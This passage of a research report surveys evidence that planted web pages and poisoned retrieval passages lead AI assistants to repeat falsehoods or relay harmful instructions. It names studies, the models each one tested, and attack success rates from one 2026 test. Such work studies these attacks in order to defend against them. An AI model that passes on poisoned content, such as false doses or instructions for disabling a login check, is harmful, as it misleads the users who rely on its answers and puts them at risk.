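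Other cases involve real harm or a near miss. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) relays a warning from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, that fake shopping sites are appearing in ChatGPT's answers. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes how a real company's fictional website and Google's AI answers convinced its author, the journalist Elliott, for a time that he had missed something major in a story. The phone numbers listed online for the company, supposedly a multinational oil-storage business, also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service and a doctor's office. Elliott could find this out by checking the numbers, but a system that ranks passages by relevance doesn't check them.

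### Which results cover 2026 models?

Much of the evidence comes from models that their makers have since replaced.

| Result | Newest models or products tested |
|---|---|
| Qian's fluent poison and the combined defenses against it | Llama 2, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B |
| One planted falsehood among ten passages (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-4o, o1-mini and Llama 3.3 |
| Zou's attack and CorruptRAG in the benchmark | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 |
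| Planted pages that contradict true answers (Choi and colleagues) | ChatGPT and Perplexity in 2025 |
| Planted pages about invented subjects | Live assistants in 2026 |
| Planted pairs with harmful instructions (Thornton) | GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

In Thornton's tests on 2026 models, attack success rates ranged from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4, an older model. Each figure comes from 15 scenarios, so GPT-5.3's true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 75%. Thornton gave the poison directly to the models along with five harmless documents, and counted an attack as successful when the output contained usable instructions for an attack, such as how to switch off a login check. This measures whether a model passes on dangerous instructions, which safety training discourages. A false drug dose or hotel limit doesn't look dangerous, so the same training may do little to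 prevent a model from repeating it.

The live tests from 2026 did use false claims, but about subjects with no true answer to compete with. The newest evidence in this report on false claims that contradict accurate pages dates from 2025. Later models may recall more facts and weigh sources better, which would help most on well-covered questions.
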